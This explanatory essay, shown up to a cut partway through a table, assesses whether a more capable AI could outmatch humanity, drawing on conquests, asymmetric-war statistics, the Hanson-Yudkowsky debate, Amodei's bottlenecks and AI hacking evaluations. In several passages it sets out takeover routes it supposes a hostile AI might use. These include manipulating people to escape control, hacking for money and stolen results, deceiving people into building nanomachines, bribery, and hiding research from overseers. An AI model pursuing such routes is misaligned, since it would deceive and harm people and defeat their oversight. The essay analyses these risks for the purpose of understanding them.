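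The largest group of allies came from Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs. Cortés claimed that the alliance was his own idea. According to SuperSummary, the historian Matthew Restall disputes this because the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to want the Aztecs' downfall. A review of Restall's work in Not Even Past describes Cortés and his captains as "puppets". Kirkus Reviews summarises Restall's view that Montezuma was a canny strategist who hoped to use the Spaniards to strengthen his own rule, and notes that most of the traditional story comes from a letter Cortés wrote to the king of Spain. This weakens Kokotajlo's case for Spanish cunning, because Cortés wanted a royal pardon and so had good reason to present his luck as a plan.

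### What is left for superior knowledge to explain

However, the Spaniards ended up ruling the country, which puppets rarely do. Montezuma and the Tlaxcalans each tried to use them, and each ended up worse off than they had expected. Eakin (2018), reviewing another of Restall's books, calls Montezuma's decision to let Cortés into the city a "monumental miscalculation". The Tlaxcalans got the victory they wanted and some privileges afterwards, but Spain broke its treaties with its allies and took control of the whole region.

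Spain defeated the Aztecs partly because Spaniards could cross the Atlantic and Aztecs could not. If an expedition failed, Spain lost a few hundred men and could send another, while the Aztecs could lose everything in one war. By 1521 the Spaniards also knew much more about the Aztecs than the Aztecs could find out about Spain. The ships depended on centuries of accumulated knowledge about navigation and shipbuilding, so individual Spaniards did not have to be cleverer than individual Aztecs to have them.

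Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he arrived. Much of what he learned came through Malintzin, an enslaved woman who became his interpreter. University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* describes her skill at turning enemies into allies. An AI that at first knew little about local politics might likewise find people willing to explain them, though the AI would depend on those people's honesty.

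Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor Atahualpa is the nearest thing in these stories to a strategy that the weaker side could not foresee. Pizarro came to a meeting under a promise of peace, ambushed Atahualpa's attendants and took him prisoner. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk compares this to cognitive uncontainability. But the Incas understood deception, and if someone had told Atahualpa about the plan, he would have recognised the danger and could have kept his army beside him. The Incas also learned from their defeats. Manco Inca, a puppet ruler who rebelled against the Spaniards, wiped out four columns of reinforcements, but by then the Spaniards had taken the capital, and he could not win it back.

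These conquests are good evidence that a small group of newcomers can take control without ever being stronger than everyone else combined. The newcomers needed divided opponents who were willing to ally with them, and a hostile AI would probably find plenty of divisions too. The conquests are much weaker evidence of how large an advantage in skill the newcomers needed, because nobody can separate the effect of skill from the effects of smallpox, steel and old grudges.

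### How often the stronger side loses a war

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, used a large database of wars instead of a few famous examples. He selected wars since 1800 that caused an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year and in which one side was much stronger. To measure strength, he multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's result, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere:

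power ratio = (strong side's population × armed forces ÷ 2) / (weak side's population × armed forces)

A war qualified if the ratio was at least 5 to 1. In 1965, the United States had 194 million people and armed forces of 2.5 million, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and armed forces of 256,000. The ratio was about 50 to 1.

Multiplying people by soldiers overstates the gap, since the United States had only about ten times as many of each. A side with 3.2 times as many of each already meets the threshold, because 3.2 × 3.2 ÷ 2 is about 5. A 3.2-fold advantage is still a much larger material advantage than an extra queen at the start of a chess game.

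Arreguín-Toft found that the weak side won nearly 30 percent of wars between unequal opponents. In a later book, he put the figure at 28.5 percent of 200 wars and showed how it had changed over time.

| Period | Wars | Won by the weak side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 51.2% |

In the 2001 study, he counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side. This may exaggerate the weak side's success in the ordinary sense, but it suits the question of who was outmatched, since a stalemate usually denies the strong side what it wants. By that test, a side with a large material advantage often fails to outmatch its opponent.

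### Does strategy explain the upsets?

Arreguín-Toft argues that weak sides win by choosing a strategy that avoids the enemy's strength. A direct strategy aims to destroy the opponent's ability to fight, usually in battles between armies, while an indirect strategy aims to destroy the opponent's will to fight. Weak sides pursue the indirect strategy through guerrilla warfare, and strong sides through what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, especially attacks on civilians.

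He argues that if both sides use the same approach, nothing protects the weak side from the difference in power, so it should lose quickly. If they use opposite approaches, the war should drag on until the strong side gives up. The results fit this prediction. Strong sides won 76 percent of the wars in which the approaches matched, and those wars lasted 2.7 years on average. Weak sides won 63 percent of the wars in which the approaches differed, which lasted 4.9 years on average.

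The 63 percent figure comes from only about 22 wars with opposite approaches, out of 170, if you add up his numbers for each period. Weak sides also couldn't choose their strategy freely. Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and people who will feed them, and a weak side with both might have done better than average whatever strategy it chose.

Changes in strategy explain little of the trend, either. The share of wars with opposite approaches rose from 5.9 percent in 1800–49 to 22.2 percent in 1950–98. If the weak side always won 24 percent of wars with matching approaches and 63 percent of wars with opposite ones, this change would have raised its overall success rate by only about 6 percentage points (0.163 × 39), but the actual rise was about 39 points. Something else must explain most of the rise, such as the growth of nationalism or the spread of modern weapons, both of which Arreguín-Toft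 discusses as rival explanations.

### The side with more to lose

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, had offered a different explanation. Algerian and Vietnamese rebels could not invade France or the United States, so neither great power was fighting for survival. Each war was total for the rebels but limited for the great power, where it competed with everything else that voters and politicians wanted.

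At the peak of the ground war in Vietnam in 1968, American troops there were less than 0.25 percent of the American population. The United States could have sent many more, but that was politically unacceptable. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's remark that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose". France defeated the rebels in the city of Algiers in 1957 and still gave up Algeria within four years, partly because its use of torture had turned French people against the war.

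Arreguín-Toft accepts that strong powers can lose the political will to continue, but he doubts that their strength predicts this. Leaders often persuade themselves that a distant war is vital. Britain fought two small republics in southern Africa because it thought control of the Cape, and ultimately of India, depended on it. Mack's theory also doesn't explain why some unequal wars end quickly, or why weak sides began to win more often.

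All these wars were between humans, and there is no reason to think that one side's generals were generally much more intelligent than the other's. The studies therefore measure the effect of material power, not of a gap in skill. They are still relevant to the argument about AI, because people would probably have a large material advantage at first, and sides with such an advantage lost more than a quarter of these wars to opponents who were no cleverer.

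The comparison is also somewhat reassuring. If Mack is right, the great powers usually lost because they could safely go home. Humanity would have nowhere to withdraw to, and people who knew that their survival was at stake would be much less likely to give up. The danger would be greater if they did not know it was at stake. Suppose stopping an AI meant shutting down data centres that hospitals and banks relied on, while experts disagreed about whether the AI was hostile. Many voters might see this as the kind of limited, expensive war that democracies abandon.

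If the AI had already gained the upper hand, people might hope to resist as guerrillas. Guerrilla warfare works best against an enemy that shows some restraint or wants to govern the population. Between 1830 and 1859, Russian troops fought Muslim tribes in the Caucasus who attacked from the forests of Chechnya and then vanished. The Russians cut down the forests until they could bring up heavy artillery, and resistance soon collapsed. An AI that did not need people, or the forests and cities where they could hide, might have even less reason for restraint.

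### Gorillas and mosquitoes

The comparison with other species involves a real difference in intelligence. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, like Bostrom, compares people's position with that of gorillas, whose ancestors gave rise to the human line about ten million years ago. He asks whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are, and calls this the gorilla problem.

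A commenter on the website of The Argument, an online magazine, objects in a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such examples are too selective. Humans control the population of horses but not that of *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that spreads malaria. People would benefit greatly from its extinction but are nowhere near achieving it. The commenter also names rats, pigeons and poison ivy as species that humans do not control.

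This is a good objection to the claim that a more intelligent species can always eliminate a less intelligent one, but a species can survive and still be under another's control. People have not exterminated gorillas, and mountain gorillas have become more numerous since the 1980s because people protect them. Gorillas' survival still depends on human decisions about forests and hunting. Humans could likewise lose control of their future to an AI without dying out.

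Conversely, people can stop a pest from harming them without exterminating it. More than 40 countries have eliminated malaria, often without eliminating the mosquitoes that could carry it. In Brazil, a campaign in the 1930s wiped out an invading African malaria mosquito, either *Anopheles gambiae* or a close relative. The mosquito was outmatched there but still flourishes in Africa. The outcome depended on how much money and effort people were willing to spend, much as in Mack's wars.

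Mosquitoes and rats also owe their survival to features that humans lack. They breed quickly, need little food and can hide almost anywhere, so a campaign that kills 99 percent of them may have to start again within a few years. Humans take about two decades to grow up, and most depend on farms, water pipes and power stations that an enemy could easily locate. In these respects humans are much more like gorillas. Humans also have abilities that none of these animals have, such as noticing a threat years in advance and agreeing on a response, but the survival of mosquitoes and rats is no evidence that these abilities would be enough.

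### Brains or accumulated culture?

Russell's comparison suggests that humans dominate gorillas because individual humans are more intelligent than individual gorillas. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that culture is the main reason. People copy one another, so useful knowledge builds up over generations until it far exceeds what anyone could work out alone.

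He describes an experiment that gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but far better at learning from a demonstration. Adults can also be helpless without the right culture. In the 1840s, the British explorer John Franklin and more than a hundred of his men died after ice trapped their ships in the Canadian Arctic, although Inuit families had lived in the region for generations. The sailors were intelligent, but they did not know how to hunt seals and build snow houses as the Inuit did.

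Henrich uses two imaginary populations to show why learning from others matters so much. Each Genius has a 1 in 10 chance of working out a certain invention alone, but has only one friend to learn from. Each Butterfly has a 1 in 1,000 chance, but has ten friends. In both groups, an attempt to learn from a friend who has the invention succeeds half the time. Let p be the share of the population that has the invention in the long run. A person lacks it only if they fail to invent it and fail to learn it from every friend:

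Geniuses: 1 − p = 0.9 × (1 − p/2), so p is about 18%

Butterflies: 1 − p = 0.999 × (1 − p/2)^10, so p is about 99.9%

The Butterflies are a hundred times worse than the Geniuses at inventing, but nearly all the Butterflies end up with the invention, while fewer than one in five Geniuses do.

Henrich's argument weakens the simplest version of the gorilla problem, in which a cleverer individual automatically dominates. A very intelligent AI that could not use anyone else's knowledge might be as helpless as a lone Genius. The argument also explains why people of the 11th century would lose to people of the 21st despite having the same brains. But some difference between individual brains must matter, since chimpanzees live in groups and copy one another without building up anything like human technology.

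The argument is less comforting if machines share what they learn. Suppose the Geniuses still have one friend each but copying always works, as it does with computer files. The equation becomes 1 − p = 0.9 × (1 − p), which is true only if p is 100 percent, so the whole population ends up with the invention. Thousands of copies of an AI could work on different problems and pass on each new skill to all the others as soon as one had learned it. Developers also train AI systems on an enormous amount of human writing, so the systems don't have to build a culture from nothing.

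Copies of an AI that share what they learn may still miss knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how a technician can tell that a delicate machine is about to fail. Sharing also spreads mistakes, and anyone who found a weakness in one copy could use it against all of them, as with the Go program KataGo, which misjudged groups of stones that formed a ring. Unlike gorillas, people can learn from the more capable side, as chess grandmasters did from AlphaZero, but only if it does not hide what it knows.

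### Memorable conquests are not a sample

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period, and found Afonso after a short search. He argues that three such conquests by people from one small region are unlikely to be a coincidence. This argument fairly answers the suggestion that Cortés was simply a genius or very lucky, but a search for successful conquerors would find some even if most conquerors failed.

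After Kokotajlo's talk, a listener asked about conquistadors who had failed. Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He thought their failures were weak evidence about conquest because there were no other empires like the Aztec and Inca for them to attack.

Some of the failures are still informative. Pánfilo de Narváez, whose force Cortés had defeated on the coast, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men. They had much the same weapons and background as Cortés's men, but they found no empire to capture and no equivalent of Tlaxcala to help them, and only four survived. Even Afonso failed to take Aden, a port near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513.

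We can't judge how likely small expeditions were to conquer empires without counting the failures. If 300 expeditions each had a 1 percent chance, three would succeed on average. If only six had set out, three successes would suggest that conquest was fairly easy. A history that covered only the successes would contain the same three stories in both cases.

Even a low success rate would leave humanity in danger, since it might face many AI systems and losing to just one would be enough. But a low rate would count against the claim that people would lose *any* serious conflict with a more capable opponent.

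Arreguín-Toft's database avoids much of this problem because it includes forgotten wars as well as famous ones. But it leaves out conquests that caused fewer than 1,000 battle deaths a year, and these probably include many of the strong side's easiest victories. It also leaves out weak states that gave in to a threat without fighting. The weak sides in his figures therefore chose to fight or had to, and many probably fought because they thought they had a chance.

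## Does an advantage in reasoning carry over to science and technology?

Stockfish can beat every human chess player, but it cannot play checkers, let alone design a drug. Its superiority does not transfer, meaning that it does not carry over to other domains. If every AI were like Stockfish, people could lose at any number of games without losing control of anything else. The argument that people would be outmatched therefore depends on an AI that can learn new domains.

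A training method can be general even if the programs it produces are not. DeepMind used the AlphaZero method to produce strong players of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but trained a separate network for each game. Language models are closer to the generality the argument depends on, since one model can write software, attempt a mathematical proof and suggest a biology experiment.

An AI can be far ahead of people in one domain without being broadly capable. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the inventor Ray Kurzweil's description of narrow AI, which performs a specific function as well as people do or better. On a single scale of intelligence, such a program ranks below people even if it beats them at that function, because people can do many other things. A single scale therefore doesn't show whether an AI is ahead in the domains that would decide a conflict.

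Strong generalists might also be impossible, or much worse than specialists at everything they do. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* raises this possibility but gives some strong replies. Somebody could build a good generalist by connecting many specialists, or an AI could be good at writing specialised programs when it needs them. For example, a language model can run Stockfish to choose a chess move. Both replies assume that very different systems can work together. The generalist would still have to choose the right specialist, and no program comparable to Stockfish exists for running a laboratory.

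### Using one ability to gain others

Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, describes most of them.

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
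| Social manipulation | gaining supporters and escaping human control |
| Hacking | stealing money, computers and infrastructure |
| Technology research | creating weapons and other new technology |
| Economic productivity | earning money to buy influence and equipment |

Bostrom argued that an AI would not need all six skills at the start, because it could use one to acquire others. If it were very good at AI research, it could improve its own social skills. A persuasive AI could recruit human researchers to improve it, and a good hacker could steal the money to hire them.

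This makes transfer easier, because an AI's skill at hacking doesn't have to resemble the skill of running a laboratory. But each conversion takes time and could go wrong. If an AI needs four conversions and has a 70 percent chance of completing each one unnoticed, it has only about a 24 percent chance of completing all four unnoticed (0.7^4). With three independent routes of this kind, the chance that at least one works rises to about 56 percent, but a failure on one route could alert people to the others.

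Some skills also require more than research. For example, an AI trying to design a version of itself that is better at manipulating people would need records of how people respond to manipulation, or would have to practise on people.

### Hanson's doubts about general ability

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly an AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could rewrite its own way of thinking to pull far ahead of everyone else within weeks or hours. According to a summary in the book, he put the chance of an AI suddenly going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at more than 10 percent, while Hanson put it at less than 1 percent.

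Hanson thought Yudkowsky overrated a single general ability to think. He distinguished a mind's architecture, or basic design, from its content, the many separate things it knows, and he thought most ability comes from content. He compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got many details right. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce a city that is suddenly far better than all the others.

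Hanson also calculated that 20 deep insights about architecture, each doubling an AI's effectiveness, would improve it by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. He thought even this would fall far short of what Yudkowsky described. In his reading of AI research, he had mostly found rearrangements of a few old ideas rather than a series of such insights.

When Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person in 2011, Yudkowsky pointed out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common underlying ability. Hanson replied that the correlation could have other causes, such as brain chemistry that affects every task. Yudkowsky also noted that a chimpanzee's brain has about a quarter the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one person. Hanson, like Henrich, attributed most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees to accumulated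 culture.

The success of language models partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. The models owe much of their ability to an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. But Hanson had admired Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky called it hopeless, and language models have since gone much further by learning from text. If one learning method can absorb what people have written about nearly every subject, an AI can acquire a lot of content without a separate breakthrough for each field.

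Hanson mainly objected to the idea that one AI would leave all the others behind. He expected competing developers to share standards and copy each other's discoveries. Yudkowsky answered that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not outrun each other than to argue that they will not outrun people. If a hundred companies had equally capable AI systems, none could dominate the rest, but all of them could still outmatch people without such systems.

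### How much could an AI learn from a falling apple?

Even an excellent learner needs data, but Yudkowsky (2008) claimed in *That Alien Message* that a superintelligence would need very little. He wrote that one connected to a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", though it might still consider Newton's simpler theory more likely.

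He supported this with a story about a world where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. The first message has 4,194,304 bits and takes about seven weeks to arrive, and the next comes ten years later. In the meantime, scientists work out that the messages are pictures of another universe, and they soon develop good theories of its physics. The senders are slow-witted beings who are running the humans' world as a simulation. The humans are in the position of an AI that has years to think about each message.

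Yudkowsky accepts the objection that a given amount of data limits what anyone can deduce, but argues that the limit is extremely high. On average, each bit can at most halve the number of equally likely hypotheses that remain. Twenty bits could therefore pick out one hypothesis from about a million, and the story's first message could in principle pick out one from 2^4,194,304, a number with more than a million digits.

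In a reply to the falling-apple passage, the computational physicist titotal argued that the number of bits matters less than what they are about. A 400-megapixel photograph taken in a room with the lens cap on contains almost no information about the room. Two or three frames of an apple could show that objects exist in three dimensions and that their speed can change. But once the AI knows that the apple accelerates steadily, the next thousand frames add very little.

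In particular, the video would not show that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons, which is several billion times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move a little over a millionth of a millimetre. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, but correcting it does not help the AI much.) If each pixel covered a millimetre, the movement would be about a millionth of a pixel.

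The webcam does show both apples accelerating downwards together, but there are simpler explanations for this than a planet outside the picture. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and protection from air currents to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory. The evidence for general relativity was even harder to get. It included a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers had measured with telescopes over many years.

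titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would consider these theories likely. Yudkowsky's words allow a weaker reading, in which it merely thinks of them. That is much more believable, but an AI that had thought of a thousand theories of gravity would still need to know which was right before it could rely on one to build something.

People have also been wrong about what data can reveal. In 1835, the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody could ever find out what the stars were made of. Within three decades, scientists were identifying elements in the Sun from dark lines in the spectrum of its light. The information had already been reaching Earth, which fits Yudkowsky's argument. But scientists could interpret it only after they had heated known elements in a laboratory and recorded the lines each one produced.

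As titotal acknowledges, a real AI could read most of what scientists have published, so it would not have to start with an apple. It might find connections people had missed, but it would still lack results from experiments that nobody had done.

### What thinking cannot speed up

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagined millions of copies of an AI that was more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and worked 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and tried to work out which parts of science it would speed up and what would still limit it.

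He borrowed the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force with more pilots than planes gains little by hiring another pilot. In the same way, extra intelligence adds little to a project that is short of something else. Amodei named five things that could run short or get in the way:

- The outside world has its own pace. Cells take time to grow, and experiments often have to follow one another.
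- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a huge increase in intelligence would let an AI predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and institutions slow things down, as the rules for clinical trials do.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

A simple calculation shows how much such limits can matter. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which people spend 50 thinking and 50 waiting for experiments. If an AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 50 = 50.5 weeks, or 50.5 percent of the original time. In general, if thinking makes up a share *t* of the project and becomes *s* times faster:

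new duration ÷ old duration = (1 − t) + t/s

| Share of the project spent thinking | Duration with thinking 100 times faster | Duration with instant thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 10% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 1% |

Making the AI even faster would hardly help with the project in the top row. The same arithmetic appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate. Hanson brought up Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and email in 1968. Engelbart hoped his team would use its tools to make ever better ones, but it never pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky explained that the tools improved only a small part of the team's work. A 50 percent improvement in something that accounts for 5 percent of performance adds only 2.5 percent. He expected an AI to do much better because it would improve the thinking itself. But if a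 project is mostly waiting, thinking accounts for only a small part of its duration.

The calculation assumes that the AI does the same experiments as people would, but a more intelligent researcher might need fewer. Suppose the 50 weeks of waiting consist of ten five-week experiments, each depending on the one before. If better planning reduces the number to four, the project takes 20.5 weeks. If the AI finds a way to run all ten at once, it takes 5.5 weeks. The speedup therefore depends heavily on whether intelligence can reduce the time spent waiting for experiments as well as the time spent thinking between them.

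Amodei thinks an advantage in reasoning can often carry over to science and technology. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Some discoveries also came much later than they could have. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Amodei heads a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in this conclusion. His examples of late discoveries also don't show how many others had to wait for data or equipment.

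Even progress ten times faster would take far longer than the weeks or hours Yudkowsky describes. Amodei rejects the idea that an AI would transform the world in days, and says intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". But he expects the limits to matter less over time, as an AI invents faster experiments or builds instruments to collect missing data.

Amodei was describing an AI that respects human wishes. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* uses the same definition of powerful AI to discuss dangers instead of benefits. An AI in conflict with people might ignore clinical trial laws and the safety of test subjects, which would weaken one of his five limits. But ignoring the rules would not make cells grow faster, and secrecy could slow the AI's work by keeping it out of the best laboratories.

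People would have to wait for experiments too. In a race between the two projects in the first calculation, the AI would finish after 50.5 weeks and people after 100. A lead of almost a year in an important weapon could decide a war. But people have many more laboratories. If they could divide the experiments equally among ten laboratories while the AI had only one, they would finish after 50 + 5 = 55 weeks, only about a month behind the AI despite thinking 100 times more slowly. The bottleneck therefore makes a sudden defeat less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that people would keep up.

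### The dispute over molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology would consist of machines that build things with atomic precision. Living cells already contain machines on this scale, such as ribosomes, so some version is physically possible. People disagree about whether an AI could invent a much more powerful version quickly and without attracting attention.

Yudkowsky has used nanotechnology for many years as an example of how an AI could gain physical power. At the end of *That Alien Message*, the humans persuade their simulators to give them internet access, then deceive one of them into assembling the first tiny machines. These build better machines, which build better ones still. All this takes three days for the simulators, during which the humans have half a billion years to think.

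In terms of the bottleneck formula, thinking is nearly the whole project in the story. The humans learn the other universe's physics from its scientific papers, work out designs in simulations, and need the outside world mainly for a few deliveries. In the 2008 debate, and later in TIME, Yudkowsky imagined an AI ordering proteins online. In the debate, he had them arrive within 72 hours. Such short delays would allow very fast progress, but only if the designs worked after very few tests.

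titotal's reply about the apple explains why they might not. Scientists usually have to isolate the thing they want to measure, often with equipment built for that one experiment. If a new kind of molecular machine failed, the AI would need to know whether the cause was its shape, the liquid around it or an impurity, and a simulation that left out the real cause would not help. In a separate post on nanotechnology in 2023, titotal found that research on building diamond structures atom by atom consisted mostly of simulations, with very little success in the laboratory. He concluded that an AI would probably need a long research programme, which people might notice.

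Protein research provides some evidence for both sides. For decades, predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence was one of the hardest problems in biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold program learned to do it well enough to win its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. This supports Yudkowsky's expectation that better reasoning could replace a lot of slow laboratory work. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment over about half a century, and no such collection exists for machines that nobody has built.

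Hanson's doubts were about manufacturing. Many producers do not fully know how they achieve their quality, and they depend on skilled workers and suppliers around the world. The more outside help an AI needed, the harder it would be to build anything in secret. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with good social skills could invent cover stories or pay bribes. Hanson answered that taking over the world might require "more than a few mail-order proteins".

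On present evidence, the claim that an AI could develop such machines in days looks much weaker than the claim that it could develop them eventually. An AI that already ran factories and laboratories could do the necessary experiments openly, perhaps as part of useful medical research. People's best protection would then be to notice what the experiments were for, which could be difficult if they did not understand the field.

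### A disputed discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had discovered an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The work was a chance to see how far an AI could get in biology with little human guidance, but scientists soon disputed how much Claude had discovered by itself.

Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that biologists at Anthropic asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, about 950 AI agents (copies of the model that can plan and carry out tasks) picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, so Anthropic hopes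 it could lead to a new way of editing genes.

Anthropic estimated that such an analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months. The agents ran for a combined 950 × 21 = 19,950 hours, about as many as one person works in ten years. The amount of useful work may have been less, since many of the agents may have examined sequences that led nowhere.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings but had shared important ones with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre worried Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic denied training Claude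 on users' conversations and said its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

If Mestre's findings reached Claude, the search is weak evidence of its ability to make discoveries. If they did not, Claude independently found a pattern that specialists had considered worth years of study. That would be impressive, but it would put Claude level with human experts on this problem, not far above them. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme. It claims only that Claude was the first to recognise the system around it, and Mestre says his team did that more than a year before Claude.

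Nobody yet knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told reporters that the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing". The search took less than a day because the DNA sequences already existed and computers could read them. Scientists have to do experiments to learn what the system does, and those take longer.

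### Novices in the laboratory

An AI without robots would need people to do its laboratory work, so it matters how much its advice improves their practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience were given a set of biology tasks in the summer of 2025. Some could use the internet and the language models of the time, while the others had only the internet.

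| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the main series of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The top row compares only four people with five, so it is almost no evidence of which group was better. The difference in growing cells could also have been due to chance, although the group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

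The trial counts against the idea that a model with a lot of scientific knowledge can quickly turn anyone into a competent laboratory worker. It does not show how much an AI could achieve by directing experienced technicians, who already know how to avoid contaminating a sample. The models tested are also more than a year old.

### Attacks on a simulated network

Hacking has few of the delays that slow down biology. An AI can try an attack, see the result within seconds and try again, so nearly the whole project can run at machine speed. If Amodei is right about what limits the returns to intelligence, progress should be faster in hacking than in biology.

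The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. It estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours to finish the attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compares models released over 18 months, with each allowed to process the same amount of text. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single attempt, in which the model could process more text, reached 22 steps.

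In April 2026, the institute reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but they show that the model could do something no earlier model had done in these tests.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no human defenders and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. A model that succeeds three times in ten might therefore fail almost every time against a well-run company, whose staff could disconnect it after its first mistake. It might still do well against the many organisations that do not monitor their networks.

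Success at hacking could help an AI in other domains, as Bostrom suggested. The AI could steal money, computing power or the unpublished results of experiments it had no laboratory to run. Stolen results would let it skip some of the waiting that Amodei describes, but only for experiments that people had already run.

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own networks, but fixing a weakness may take longer than exploiting it. A hospital cannot always shut down its systems to install an update, and some organisations leave known weaknesses open for months. An AI's advantage in hacking would then depend partly on how slowly people fixed weaknesses, even those another AI had already identified for them.

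## Does an advantage in reasoning carry over to strategy, politics and persuasion?

A chemist can often find out within weeks whether a new reaction works. A government that changes its energy policy may wait ten years for the results, and economists will still disagree about how much the policy contributed to them. An AI could therefore be far ahead of people in chemistry and hacking but have a much smaller advantage in politics.

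### Engineers and chief executives

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that extra intelligence is worth less the further ahead a plan reaches. They expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science, where people can judge a piece of work on its own merits, as engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it. Nobody can judge a strategy for a country's next 30 years that way.

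Long-range plans depend on how huge numbers of people react to events and to each other, and small errors in a forecast build up. Beyond some point, a sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. Large computer models help predict the weather for up to a couple of weeks, but after that the usual weather for the season is about as good a guide.

Barak and Edelman also think AI should be compared with people who have AI systems of their own, including ones that only do short, well-defined tasks. Most discussions, they say, don't do this. They would compare a company that has a human chief executive and AI engineers with one that AI runs entirely. If an AI executive is not much better than a human one at long-range strategy, the second company will not greatly outperform the first. For people to lose control, AIs with long-term goals would have to be much more useful in several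 key domains than AIs without such goals.

Long-range strategy may also be hard to train. If an AI gets a reward only after 50 steps, and each step has a 10 percent chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.5 percent (0.9^50) of its attempts will reach the reward. A chess program can still learn by playing millions of games, but nobody can replay a decade of politics to give an AI the same practice.

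For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman used Swedish men's cognitive scores from army entrance tests. A score one standard deviation above average is higher than about 84 percent of scores.

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
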